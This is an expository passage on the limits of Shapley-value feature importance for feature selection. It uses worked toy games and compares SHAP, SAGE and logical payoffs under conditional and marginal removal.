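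Fryer and colleagues mention another substitute, balanced contributions, which can replace every axiom except efficiency. It requires that, for any two features, adding the first to the game changes the second's score by the same amount as adding the second changes the first's. Without feature 3, feature 1 would score 1.5, so it loses half a point when feature 3 joins. Without feature 1, feature 3 would score 6.5, so it also loses half a point when feature 1 joins. For feature 1 to drop to zero, feature 3 would also have to lose 1.5 points because of a feature that the best model does not use. Requiring equal changes may be a reasonable compromise between two people who get in each other's way, but it has little to do with which features a model needs.

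### How little the null player axiom excludes

Of the four axioms, only the null player axiom directly assigns zero credit to a feature, and it does not apply if the feature improves even one coalition, as feature 1 does in the taxicab game. With 20 features, that one coalition can be any of the 524,288 that a feature can join.

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) criticise the axiom for this. They simulate an outcome that depends on one feature, and add a second that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first but no effect of its own. The second feature gets a positive Shapley score. If the payoff is the share of variance explained, the second feature explains 36% alone and adds nothing to the first, so it receives 18% of the credit. They write that a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the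 outcome and of all other features. This is slightly too strong, since two noise features can be correlated with each other and still be null players. But any correlation with a useful feature will normally earn some credit.

The minimal axiom, a proposed stricter condition, gives a feature a score of zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what all the other features provide. Two duplicate features would then both score zero, so the proposal assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others.

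Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how uncertain inputs affect the output of a simulation, similarly require that an input with a coefficient of zero in a linear model have an importance of zero. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this the exclusion property, and note that the Shapley value's failure to satisfy it is known as "Shapley's joke". They propose an alternative that divides the variance in proportion to what the inputs contribute. *Beyond Shapley Values* compares the two methods on a model that adds X₁ and X₂ and ignores a third input, X₃, that is correlated with X₁. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley shares are 34%, 50% and 16%, while the proportional shares are 50%, 50% and zero. The proportional shares still add up to the whole variance, so the method keeps efficiency but gives up additivity.

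### When features cost something

So far, adding a feature has never lowered the payoff. In practice, extra features often cost money to collect or make a model harder to maintain. Suppose each feature in the taxicab game carries a penalty λ, so that the payoff of a coalition S becomes C(S) − λ|S|. The penalty lowers each feature's marginal contribution by λ in every coalition, so the Shapley values become 1 − λ, 3 − λ and 6 − λ.

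The best subset is {3} for every λ between 0 and 10. Its payoff is 10 − λ, and adding another feature lowers it. A natural way to select features by their scores is to keep those that score above zero.

| Cost per feature | Shapley values | Sum of scores | Payoff of {3} | Features above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 4 | 4 | 8 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | −3, −1, 2 | −2 | 6 | 3 |
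| 8 | −7, −5, −2 | −14 | 2 | none |

The cut-off removes feature 2 only once λ reaches 3, although even a tiny positive λ makes the feature not worth including. From λ = 6 onwards, it also removes feature 3, which would still give a net gain of up to 4 points. The cut-off therefore chooses correctly only when λ is at least 3 and less than 6.

Efficiency explains why the fourth column differs from the third. The scores have to add up to the payoff of the full set, 10 − 3λ, which includes penalties for two features that the best model, worth 10 − λ, leaves out. Fryer and colleagues point out that efficiency treats the full model as the final outcome, whereas feature selection is worthwhile only because some smaller model may be better. The problem arises for any payoff that can fall as features are added. They give two popular examples, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise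 a statistical model for each parameter it uses. Dividing the best model's payoff instead would avoid counting penalties for unneeded features, but we would have to find the best model first.

### The dispute over the axioms

Critics of the axioms raise two different objections, both described as objections to additivity. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman object to the efficiency axiom because they see no reason why importance scores should add up to a total, especially when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important, but they consider the meaning of a leave-one-out score clear. Under their own axioms, a feature has zero importance exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it, and the scores need not add up to anything.

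*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* instead criticizes the additivity axiom, which concerns sums of games. Kumar and colleagues say that adding two games has no particular meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". They also consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected prediction is zero, so the Shapley value splits the prediction equally among all the features. If there are two features, with values of 1 and 100, each gets 50.

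Yet the same paper shows why one might want to keep additivity. Without it, a rule could split the full payoff equally among all the features that are not null players and still satisfy the other three axioms. In the taxicab game, each feature would get 3⅓ points, which is a worse guide to the best subset than the Shapley values of 1, 3 and 6. Dropping additivity makes it possible to score unneeded features correctly, but the remaining axioms don't determine which rule would do so.

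Verdinelli and Wasserman also object to using every submodel, because most submodels predict badly. In a related objection, Kumar and colleagues describe each marginal contribution as an answer to why one would use a particular coalition with the feature rather than without it. They doubt that averaging all these answers gives a sensible summary, because some comparisons are more relevant than others.

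In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi and colleagues agree that the axioms do little to justify using the Shapley value to explain models, but they disagree with Verdinelli and Wasserman about efficiency. They argue that it is the one axiom worth insisting on, because it ties the scores to the quantity they are supposed to explain. This is reasonable for explanation. If a bank wants to know why a model predicted a 12% risk of default rather than the average of 5%, scores that add up to the 7-point difference are useful, but a modeller deciding which features to drop has no such total to account for.

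The axioms are much easier to defend as conditions for dividing a cost fairly. Márkus and colleagues show that, under the Shapley value, no group of airport users pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. No group therefore has a reason to leave and build its own runway. Even here, though, the Shapley value is only one of several reasonable rules. Applying some of the rules in Thomson's survey to the taxi fares gives:

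| Rule | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passenger 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each stretch equally (the Shapley value) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Pay in proportion to the solo fare | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Pay equal amounts, as far as the solo fares allow | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Save equal amounts, but never receive money | 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Pay for any new stretch, in the order 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only the last rule matches the best subset, because someone put the passenger with the longest ride first. The other rules express different ideas of fairness, but all charge passenger 2 something for taking the ride.

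Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms do not guarantee in general that ranking by Shapley value is a good way to choose features, and are sometimes a reason against it. The derivation from the three simpler games supports this, since the credit given to features 1 and 2 follows from the axioms themselves. Fryer and colleagues also conclude that the value's relevance to a task depends on the payoff function and on how features are removed from the model, and that justifying this relevance from the axioms takes considerable work.

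They also suggest looking at alternatives from game theory, and mention an "inessential player" axiom, which they describe as giving zero to players that are not essential. This axiom is no stricter than the null player axiom. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, define it for games in which some players need permission from others before they can cooperate. A player is inessential if that player and all of its subordinates are null players. Without a hierarchy, no player has subordinates, so the axiom is the same as the null player axiom and does not change the credit given to features 1 and 2.

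The hierarchy can remove that credit. If features 1 and 2 need permission from feature 3, every coalition without feature 3 has a payoff of zero. Features 1 and 2 become null players, and feature 3 gets all 10 points. But to set up this hierarchy, the modeller must already know that feature 3 is the one to keep.

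## When an unneeded feature outranks a needed one

Credit for unneeded features does little harm if the needed features rank above them. The best subset is the top feature, {3}, in the taxicab game and the top two, {d, k}, in the bank example. A low threshold would include extra features, but a modeller who knew how many to keep would choose correctly in both games. In other games, an unneeded feature ranks above a needed one.

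### A guarantee for pairs of features

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) proves that if feature i adds no information about the target to a model that already has feature j, but j does add information to a model that already has i, then j has the higher Shapley value. In the taxicab game, feature 3 makes the other two uninformative and feature 2 makes feature 1 uninformative, so the theorem correctly predicts the ranking 3, 2, 1.

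The proof compares what i and j would add to the same coalition. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other leaves

φⱼ − φᵢ = Σ v(S) · [C(S ∪ {j}) − C(S ∪ {i})], with v(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither feature. For features 3 and 2 of the taxicab game, S can be empty or {1}, each with weight ½, and the difference is ½(10 − 7) + ½(10 − 7) = 3.

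All the weights are positive, so j ranks at least as high as i if C(S ∪ {j}) is never below C(S ∪ {i}). Because i adds nothing once j is present, C(S ∪ {j}) equals C(S ∪ {i, j}). That can't be below C(S ∪ {i}), since an extra feature never lowers the payoff. Feature j ranks strictly higher because it adds something to i.

This proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the theorem states. Suppose we want to predict the temperature. Cloud cover explains 10% of its variance. A thermometer shows the temperature plus an independent error, and explains 70%. A log records the error. The log has no information about the temperature, with or without cloud cover, so the theorem as stated implies that cloud cover should score higher than the log. But subtracting the logged error from the thermometer reading gives the exact temperature, and the Shapley values are 0.80 for the thermometer, 0.15 for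 the log and 0.05 for cloud cover. The theorem's assumptions exclude exact relationships like this one, but a little extra noise in the thermometer would satisfy them and barely change the scores. The guarantee holds if i adds nothing to any coalition that contains j, as in the taxicab game.

### The secret-holder game

In a game by Fryer and colleagues, feature 1 is like the error log. It is worthless alone, but adding it to any other coalition raises the payoff to the maximum.

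| Coalition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| {1} | 0 |
| {2} or {3} | 7 |
| {2, 3} | 7 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 10 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 |

Two thermometers that always have the same error, and a record of that error, produce exactly these payoffs. This requires the temperature to have a variance of 7 and the error a variance of 3, with payoffs measured in tenths of the variance explained. The second thermometer adds nothing to the first because it has the same error.

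Feature 1 contributes nothing if it is added first and 3 if it is added later, so its Shapley value is ⅔ · 3 = 2. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they split the other 8 points equally and get 4 each. Keeping the top two features therefore selects {2, 3}, with a payoff of 7, although either of the other pairs would give 10.

The best subsets here are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Both include feature 1, while features 2 and 3 are replaceable rather than unneeded. The mistake is to keep both of them and drop feature 1. Feature 3 becomes unneeded if C({3}) is 6 instead of 7 and C({1, 3}) is 9 instead of 10, because the only best subset is then {1, 2}. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 4.5 and 3.5, so feature 3 still outranks feature 1.

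That changed game also satisfies the stronger condition for Ma and Tourani's theorem, because feature 3 adds nothing to any coalition that contains feature 2. The theorem correctly ranks feature 2 above feature 3, but it doesn't guarantee that feature 1, which the model needs for a different reason, also ranks above feature 3.

Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social ranking for feature selection*, blame the additivity axiom. They split the original secret-holder game into two simpler games. (They subtract 10 from every payoff, which leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.)

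| What earns the payment | Payment | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 together with 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| feature 2 or 3 | 7 | 0 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Sum | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Feature 1 is essential in the first game, where the others can replace each other, and useless in the second. The Shapley value ranks the features sensibly in each game, but Gourvès and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to add up these opposite roles.

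Let the first payment be a and the second b. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2a/3, and each of the others has a/6 + b/2, so feature 1 ranks first only if a is greater than b. But it belongs to every best subset whenever a is positive, however large b is, because someone choosing two features can collect both payments.

The leave-one-out score is additive, and it puts feature 1 first in this game, with scores of 3, 0 and 0. Gourvès and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that anyone who wants to avoid redundant features should not use the Shapley value or any other additive method. They even suggest leave-one-out as an approximation to the ranking method they favour. Leave-one-out still has a weakness in this game, because keeping only the features with positive scores would leave feature 1 alone, with a payoff of 0.

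The Shapley ranking also depends on the number of thermometers. With m identical thermometers, the log's Shapley value is 3m/(m + 1) and each thermometer's is 7/m + 3/(m(m + 1)).

| Thermometers | Log | Each thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The log ranks last with two or three thermometers but first with four. Keeping the top two features then gives a best subset. The extra thermometers add no new information, but they reduce one another's credit enough to correct the ranking.

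### A noisy summary of three causes

Ma and Tourani give two examples in which an unneeded feature ranks first. They use the Markov boundary to identify the needed features. A Markov blanket is a set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. A Markov boundary is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket. If the model can learn any pattern, and the payoff is highest only when the model gets the target's probabilities right, a Markov boundary reaches the highest payoff and removing any of its features lowers it.

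A target can have more than one boundary. In the income example, total income is one, and wages together with other income is another. Ma and Tourani exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means the variables are independent only where the arrows of the causal diagram imply it, not through coincidence or an exact formula. The target then has only one boundary, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. This boundary is the best subset, and every feature outside it is unneeded.

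Their first example has three independent causes, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each with variance 4. The target Y is their sum plus noise with variance 4. A fourth feature, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise, also with variance 4. For example, Y could be a household's monthly spending, the causes its spending on rent, food and transport, and Z a rough guess at the total of those three. (Ma and Tourani use other letters, which would clash with C and S here.)

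The payoff is R², the share of Y's variance that a linear regression explains. Y has a variance of 16, and 12 of that comes from the causes, so no model can have an R² above 12/16 = ¾.

| Features in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| one cause | 1/4 |
| Z | 9/16 |
| two causes | 1/2 |
| one cause and Z | 7/12 |
| two causes and Z | 5/8 |
| three causes | 3/4 |
| three causes and Z | 3/4 |

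Z alone does well because it reflects all three causes. Its variance is 16, of which 12 comes from the causes, so it explains three quarters of their combined variance, or 9 of the 16 units of variance in Y. Z becomes less useful as the model gains causes. If the model has two causes, Z can add information only about the third, which has variance 4. Half of Z's remaining variance is noise, so it explains 2 of those 4 units, which raises R² from 8/16 to 10/16. If the model has all three causes, Z adds nothing. The best subset is therefore {X₁, X₂, X₃}, which is also the Markov boundary.

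Each feature is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or fourth, so its Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each position:

| Position | Z adds | A cause adds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.255 | 0.165 |

Z's Shapley value is exactly 49/192, and each cause's is 95/576. Z contributes nothing when it is added last, but it contributes more than a cause in every earlier position, and its large early contributions outweigh the zero.

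Keeping the top three features selects Z and two of the causes, which gives an R² of 5/8 instead of the ¾ that all three causes would give. The ranking is right for models with one or two features, because Z is the best single feature by a wide margin and Z with one cause beats any two causes. The error appears only when the model can include all three causes.

Removing features one at a time, lowest-ranked first, does not help. The first feature removed is a cause, and losing it lowers R² to 5/8. If we then recompute the scores, Z gets 0.34 and the remaining causes get 0.14 each, so the next feature removed is also a cause. Ma and Tourani point out that elimination methods can also keep features that the model does not need. Here, a modeller who stops before losing any accuracy keeps Z, because it ranks above the features that the model does need.

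The result does not depend on giving Z exactly the right amount of noise. With noise of variance s, its Shapley value is

φ_Z = ¼ · [9/(12 + s) + 4/(8 + s) + 1/(4 + s)]

and it stays ahead of the causes until s reaches about 8.8, more than twice the variance of any one cause. Keeping the top three features then costs s/(4(4 + s)) in R². The cost is 0.125 in the original example and reaches about 0.17 just before Z loses first place.

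At the other extreme, if Z had no noise, it would be the best subset by itself and should rank first. Any noise makes it strictly unneeded. But with a noise variance of 0.04, Z alone still has an R² of 0.7475, and a modeller might reasonably prefer it to three features that reach 0.75. The ranking then disagrees with the best subset because that subset is chosen for the highest payoff, however small the gain, and the ranking does little harm.

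Ma and Tourani also prove that, under faithfulness, a feature is a direct cause or a direct effect of the target exactly when it adds something to every coalition. Z can join eight coalitions and adds something to seven of them. Its zero contribution to the eighth shows that Z has no direct link to Y, but averaging the eight contributions hides this. Zheng and Raskutti cite Markov boundary examples as a reason to replace the average. However, a feature that adds nothing to one coalition may still be needed. The error log adds nothing on its own, but it belongs to the Markov boundary because the error is another cause of the thermometer reading.

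### One unneeded feature against two needed ones

In the first example, the three causes together still get almost twice as much credit as Z. In Ma and Tourani's second example, an unneeded feature gets more credit than all the needed features combined.

Feature Z now takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability. Feature A is usually 1 when Z is 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Feature B is usually 1 when Z is 2 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Each departs from this pattern 5% of the time, independently of the other. The target Y depends only on A and B:

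| A | B | Probability that Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Y is usually 1 when A and B match, like a staircase light that is on when its two switches are in the same position. Knowing only A or only B is almost no help in predicting Y. Z can be used to estimate both A and B well, but knowing their actual values is better.

The payoff is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, minus the 0.5 that guessing would achieve.

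| Features in the model | Accuracy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| Z | 0.8235 | 0.3235 |
| Z with A or B | 0.8597 | 0.3597 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.4 |

(The paper prints 0.0525 for the accuracy of A or B alone. This is a misplaced decimal point, and the Shapley values in the paper agree with 0.525.)

Z adds 0.3235 to the empty coalition, which has weight ⅓. It adds 0.3597 − 0.025 = 0.3347 to {A} and to {B}, which have weight ⅙ each, and nothing to {A, B}. Its Shapley value is 0.219, while A and B get 0.090 each, or 0.181 together. Z gets 55% of the credit, although the best subset, {A, B}, does not include it.

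Again, the ranking is right for choosing a single feature, since Z alone predicts Y far more accurately than A or B alone. The top two features are Z and either A or B, which give about 86% accuracy instead of 90%. The loss is modest, but someone who read the scores as causal importance would wrongly conclude that Z matters more than both direct causes together, even though Z affects Y only through them.

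Ma and Tourani present both examples as showing that an unneeded feature can outrank a needed one, and leave open how often this happens in real data. The ranking also depends on the payoff function. Fryer and colleagues found in simulations that the needed features rank first in both examples under one alternative payoff function.

### What makes a ranking safe

In all three failures, the feature that ranks too high performs better than its rival when each is used alone, but worse when each is added to the other features in a best subset.

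| Game | Payoffs alone | Payoffs with the rest of a best subset |
|---|---|---|
| Secret holder: feature 2 against feature 1 | 7 against 0 | 7 against 10, with feature 3 |
| Three causes: Z against X₁ | 0.563 against 0.25 | 0.625 against 0.75, with X₂ and X₃ |
| Two switches: Z against A | 0.324 against 0.025 | 0.360 against 0.4, with B |

In game theory, the condition that rules out such a reversal is called desirability. Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024), in *Desirability and social rankings*, call player j at least as desirable as player i if replacing i with j never lowers a coalition's payoff, and strictly more desirable if it also raises the payoff of at least one coalition. If j is at least as desirable as i, every difference in the sum for φⱼ − φᵢ is zero or positive, so j's Shapley value is at least as high as i's, and it is higher if j is strictly more desirable.

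If we can compare every pair of features in this way, rank-and-keep is safe for any k. Any other subset of k features contains a feature from outside the top k and lacks one from inside it. Replacing the first with the second cannot lower the payoff. Repeating such swaps produces the top k, so no other subset of that size can have a higher payoff. Every pair can be compared this way in the taxicab game, the chain of three variables and the bank example.

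However, some pairs of features may not be comparable, as the three failures show. A reversal can lead to an error, but doesn't always. With four thermometers, for example, the log is still less useful than a thermometer when each is used alone, and more useful when each is added to another thermometer, yet the ranking selects the right pair.

The ranking is also safe for k = 1 if a single feature makes all the others uninformative, as the accurate thermometer did when the others were cheap. That feature is a best subset by itself, and Ma and Tourani's theorem guarantees that it ranks first. The theorem does not cover cases where it takes several features together to make an unneeded one uninformative. Z still adds plenty of information to X₁ alone, or to X₁ and X₂, so it gets credit for joining any coalition that lacks at least one cause. Each cause gets little credit when it joins a coalition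 that contains Z but not the other causes.

Some reversals take little computation to detect. If one feature has the higher payoff alone but the other has the higher leave-one-out score, neither is at least as desirable as the other. This check detects all three failures. With n features, it needs only the n single-feature models, the full model and the n models that leave one feature out. It can miss a reversal that occurs only in coalitions of intermediate size, so passing it does not prove that the ranking is reliable.

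## How the choice of payoff changes the result in fitted models

The toy games used payoffs set by hand. With real data, the modeller has to compute a payoff for every coalition and can do so in several ways. A feature can receive credit under one payoff and be a null player under another, even if the data and the fitted model stay the same.

### Four payoffs for the same two features

Suppose that house prices depend only on floor area. A model that has learned this relationship exactly does not use the number of rooms. But larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the room count explains 40% of the variance in price when it is the only feature.

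For a refitted payoff, the modeller trains a new model on each coalition and measures its fit with R² or with a likelihood, which is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outcomes. In tenths of the variance explained, the payoff is 4 for the room count, 10 for floor area, and 10 for both together, so the Shapley values are again 2 for the room count and 8 for floor area. This payoff measures how much information a set of features holds about the outcome, regardless of how the full model uses it. It takes a lot of computation, because n features require 2ⁿ models.

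SHAP needs only one fitted model. It takes one case, such as a house, and sets C(S) to the model's average prediction when we know only the features in S. Suppose the average prediction over all houses is $300,000, the prediction for this house is $400,000, and the average prediction for houses with the same number of rooms is $340,000. Measured in thousands of dollars from the overall average, the payoffs are 40 for the room count, 100 for floor area and 100 for both. The SHAP values are therefore 20 for the room count and 80 for floor area. To rank features, practitioners repeat this for many cases and average the absolute values.

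SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, also uses a single fitted model, but its payoff is the model's accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it as

C(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S, Y)]

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, f_S is the model's average prediction given the features in S, and f_∅ is its average prediction overall. The payoff is the reduction in loss from knowing S. In the house example, with squared error, it gives 4, 10 and 10 again. By additivity, a SAGE value is also the average of the Shapley values that explain the loss on each case. Rankings by mean absolute SHAP value lose this property, because they discard the signs before averaging.

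A logical payoff records only whether the known features determine the prediction. C(S) is 1 if every possible input that matches this house on the features in S gets the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. The floor area alone determines the predicted price, but the room count alone does not.

SHAP and SAGE both need a way to fill in the features outside S. The calculations above use conditional removal, which averages over houses that resemble this one on the known features. Marginal removal draws the missing values from the whole data set, regardless of the known ones. If we keep this house's room count but draw floor areas from all houses, the average prediction goes back to $300,000, because the model does not use the room count.

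| Payoff | Rooms alone | Area alone | Both | Score for rooms | Score for area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted R², in tenths | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| SHAP, conditional, in $1,000s | 40 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| SHAP, marginal, in $1,000s | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SAGE, conditional, in tenths | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| SAGE, marginal, in tenths | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Logical | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

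The room count is unneeded in all six games but is a null player in only three, where the null player axiom gives it zero credit. In the other three, it gets a fifth of the total because it is correlated with floor area.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, under which a feature can get a positive score even if the model does not use it. They consider this desirable in some cases. In practice they sample from the marginal distribution because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. They note that the resulting scores reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each feature.

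Marginal removal also has drawbacks. It can combine the room count of a studio flat with the floor area of a mansion, although the model was never trained on such houses. It also makes the scores depend on arbitrary choices during training. If the data include floor area in both square metres and square feet, a model may happen to use only one column, and the other then scores zero. Conditional removal always gives the two columns equal scores.

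### Why SAGE succeeded with the noisy summary

Fryer and colleagues tested SHAP and SAGE on the two examples by Ma and Tourani in which an unneeded feature has the highest Shapley value. In the first, the unneeded feature Z is a noisy summary of the three causes of Y. They generated a million samples and fitted a model with XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Z had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.4, against 1.1 for each cause. The order was reversed with SAGE, which gave Z a value of about 1 and each cause about 4.

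In the second example, where the needed features are A and B, SHAP again ranked Z first and SAGE ranked it last.

The two methods may have differed in how they filled in the missing features as well as in their payoffs, so their results alone don't show that the loss is a better payoff than the prediction. We can separate the two explanations by calculating the scores for a model that has learned the ideal prediction in the first example, X₁ + X₂ + X₃, exactly. Each cause and each noise term has a variance of 4, and SAGE uses squared error.

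| Method | Z | Each cause | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 1.21 | 1.15 | Z |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0 | 1.60 | the causes |
| SAGE, conditional | 4.08 | 2.64 | Z |
| SAGE, marginal | 0 | 4 | the causes |
| SHAP in the simulation | 1.4 | 1.1 | Z |
| SAGE in the simulation | 1 | 4 | the causes |

In this calculation, the ranking depends only on how we fill in the missing features. Under both payoffs, Z ranks first with conditional removal and is a null player with marginal removal. The conditional SAGE values are 16 times the Shapley values for refitted R², because Y has a variance of 16 and the model is ideal.

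The simulated SAGE values are close to the marginal calculation, and the simulated SHAP values are closer to the conditional one. Judging by this match, SAGE probably succeeded because its usual implementation samples from the marginal distribution. If so, Z's score of 1 instead of 0 means that the fitted trees still made some use of Z, which is plausible because Z is the best single predictor of Y.

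The same explanation applies to the second example. For an ideal model that predicts Y's probability from A and B, conditional SAGE with squared error would give Z about 49% of the credit and A and B about 26% each, while marginal SAGE would give Z none.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They argue that marginal versions of SAGE are suitable for judging whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, and that conditional SAGE is not. They reason that training leads a well-fitted model to rely mainly on the features that are informative given the rest. Marginal removal then measures what the model relies on. If training leaves the model relying on unneeded features, for example because the sample is small, marginal scores will credit those features too.

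### A needed feature with a score of zero

Fryer and colleagues also simulated 6,561 regression data sets modelled on the secret-holder game. Here both SHAP and SAGE misranked the features.

In the toy game, feature 1 and either of the others already reach the maximum payoff. In the simulated example, the full model has a payoff of 1.52 and no pair of features gets above 0.34, so the best subset needs all three features. Someone who had to keep only two might choose the wrong pair, but even the best pair would lose more than three quarters of the payoff. The example shows that the scores can order features badly, but it does not show an unneeded feature displacing a needed one.

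Marginal SAGE can still miss a needed feature completely. This happens in the earlier example of one thermometer and its error log when the temperature has a variance of 7 and the error a variance of 3. The ideal model subtracts the logged error from the reading.

If we know only the reading, marginal removal replaces the logged error with its average of zero. The prediction is then the raw reading, with a mean squared error of 3, so the payoff is 7 − 3 = 4. If we know only the logged error, the model subtracts it from the average reading. This adds noise to the prediction and raises the mean squared error from 7 to 10, so the payoff is −3. Both features predict the temperature exactly and have a payoff of 7.

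| Order of arrival | Reading adds | Log adds |
|---|---|---|
| reading, then log | 4 | 3 |
| log, then reading | 10 | −3 |
| Average | 7 | 0 |

The log gets no credit, although the model would not be exact without it, because its gain in one order cancels its loss in the other. Refitting the models removes that loss. A model trained on the log alone would learn not to use it, so the log's payoff would be 0 instead of −3, and its Shapley value would be 1.05.

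The same cancellation can occur with other numbers. If a linear model is exactly right apart from independent noise, each feature's marginal SAGE score with squared error is its coefficient multiplied by its covariance with the outcome. A feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome scores zero, no matter how much the model needs it. An unneeded feature with a coefficient of zero also scores zero, so a zero score does not show whether the model needs a feature.

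Marginal SHAP does distinguish them. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value for a case is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, so the mean absolute SHAP value is zero only if the coefficient is zero or the feature never varies. The log would score about 1.4 and the reading about 2.5. Marginal SHAP therefore identifies the features that the model uses, which may include unneeded ones. In the income example, if the lender's model added up wages and other income, marginal SHAP would give the total no credit, even though the total by itself is the best subset.

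### The taxicab game in simulated data

The fourth simulation reproduces the taxicab game. In their February 2021 preprint, Fryer and colleagues report payoffs of 210, 371 and 546 when each of the three features is used alone, and Shapley values of 70, 151 and 325. These Shapley values follow from the payoffs as they do in the toy game.

However, the payoffs do not seem to match the description of the data. The stated means of 5, 10 and 20 and variance of 1 give payoffs of about 174, 299 and 401, and Shapley values of roughly 58, 121 and 223.

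The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument. Feature 3 alone is the best subset under either set of payoffs, but features 1 and 2 together get 40% of the credit with the reported payoffs and 45% with the recalculated ones. Feature 3 also ranks first in both cases, so although the simulation shows unneeded features getting credit, someone who kept only the top feature would still choose the best subset.

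### Features that appear in no explanation

Other critics start from individual predictions. They look for the smallest changes or the shortest lists of known feature values that determine a classifier's prediction, then compare those lists with the SHAP values. A list is irreducible if it determines the prediction but would no longer do so if any one of its features were removed. These critics call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible list.

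*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features. The classifier returns the value of feature 2 when feature 1 is 1, and the value of feature 3 when feature 1 is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. The values of features 1 and 2 are enough to determine this prediction, and every set of features that determines it includes both, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Yet feature 3 has a SHAP value of 1/8 if all inputs are equally likely.

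The credit arises in the same way as in the taxicab game. Once we know that feature 1 is 1, feature 3 makes no difference. But if feature 3 arrives before feature 1, learning its value raises the average prediction, from ½ to ¾ when it arrives first and from ¼ to ½ when only feature 2 has already arrived. Weighted by ⅓ and ⅙, these two gains of ¼ add up to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

In this example the relevant features still rank higher, with SHAP values of −1/4 and −3/8. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, construct a regression tree in which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. The tree predicts 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it predicts −½ if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which the tree predicts 1.

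| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 alone determines the prediction, but its SHAP value is 0 because it contributes ¼ when added first and −¼ when added second. Feature 2 contributes ½ when added first and 0 when added second, so its SHAP value is ¼. Feature 2 therefore gets all the credit, even though it is not needed. This cannot happen with refitted R², where no contribution is negative.

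Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the payoff, so they keep the Shapley formula and propose a logical payoff, which is 1 if a coalition's features settle the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, the payoff is 1 for feature 1 alone and for features 1 and 2 together, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They also prove that an irrelevant feature, meaning one that belongs to no irreducible list, always scores zero under this payoff. If adding a feature to some coalition settled the prediction for the first time, we could remove features from the enlarged coalition until removing any other would leave the prediction unsettled. The added feature would remain, because the coalition was not enough without it, so it would belong to an irreducible list. An irrelevant feature therefore adds nothing to any coalition, which makes it a null player.

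For numerical predictions, the result depends on what counts as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues treat two predictions as similar if they differ by no more than a tolerance, and set it at 0.5 in the example. 3/2 is then similar to 1, so feature 2 also determines the prediction and each feature scores ½. The example needs a tolerance slightly below 0.5 to give scores of 1 and 0.

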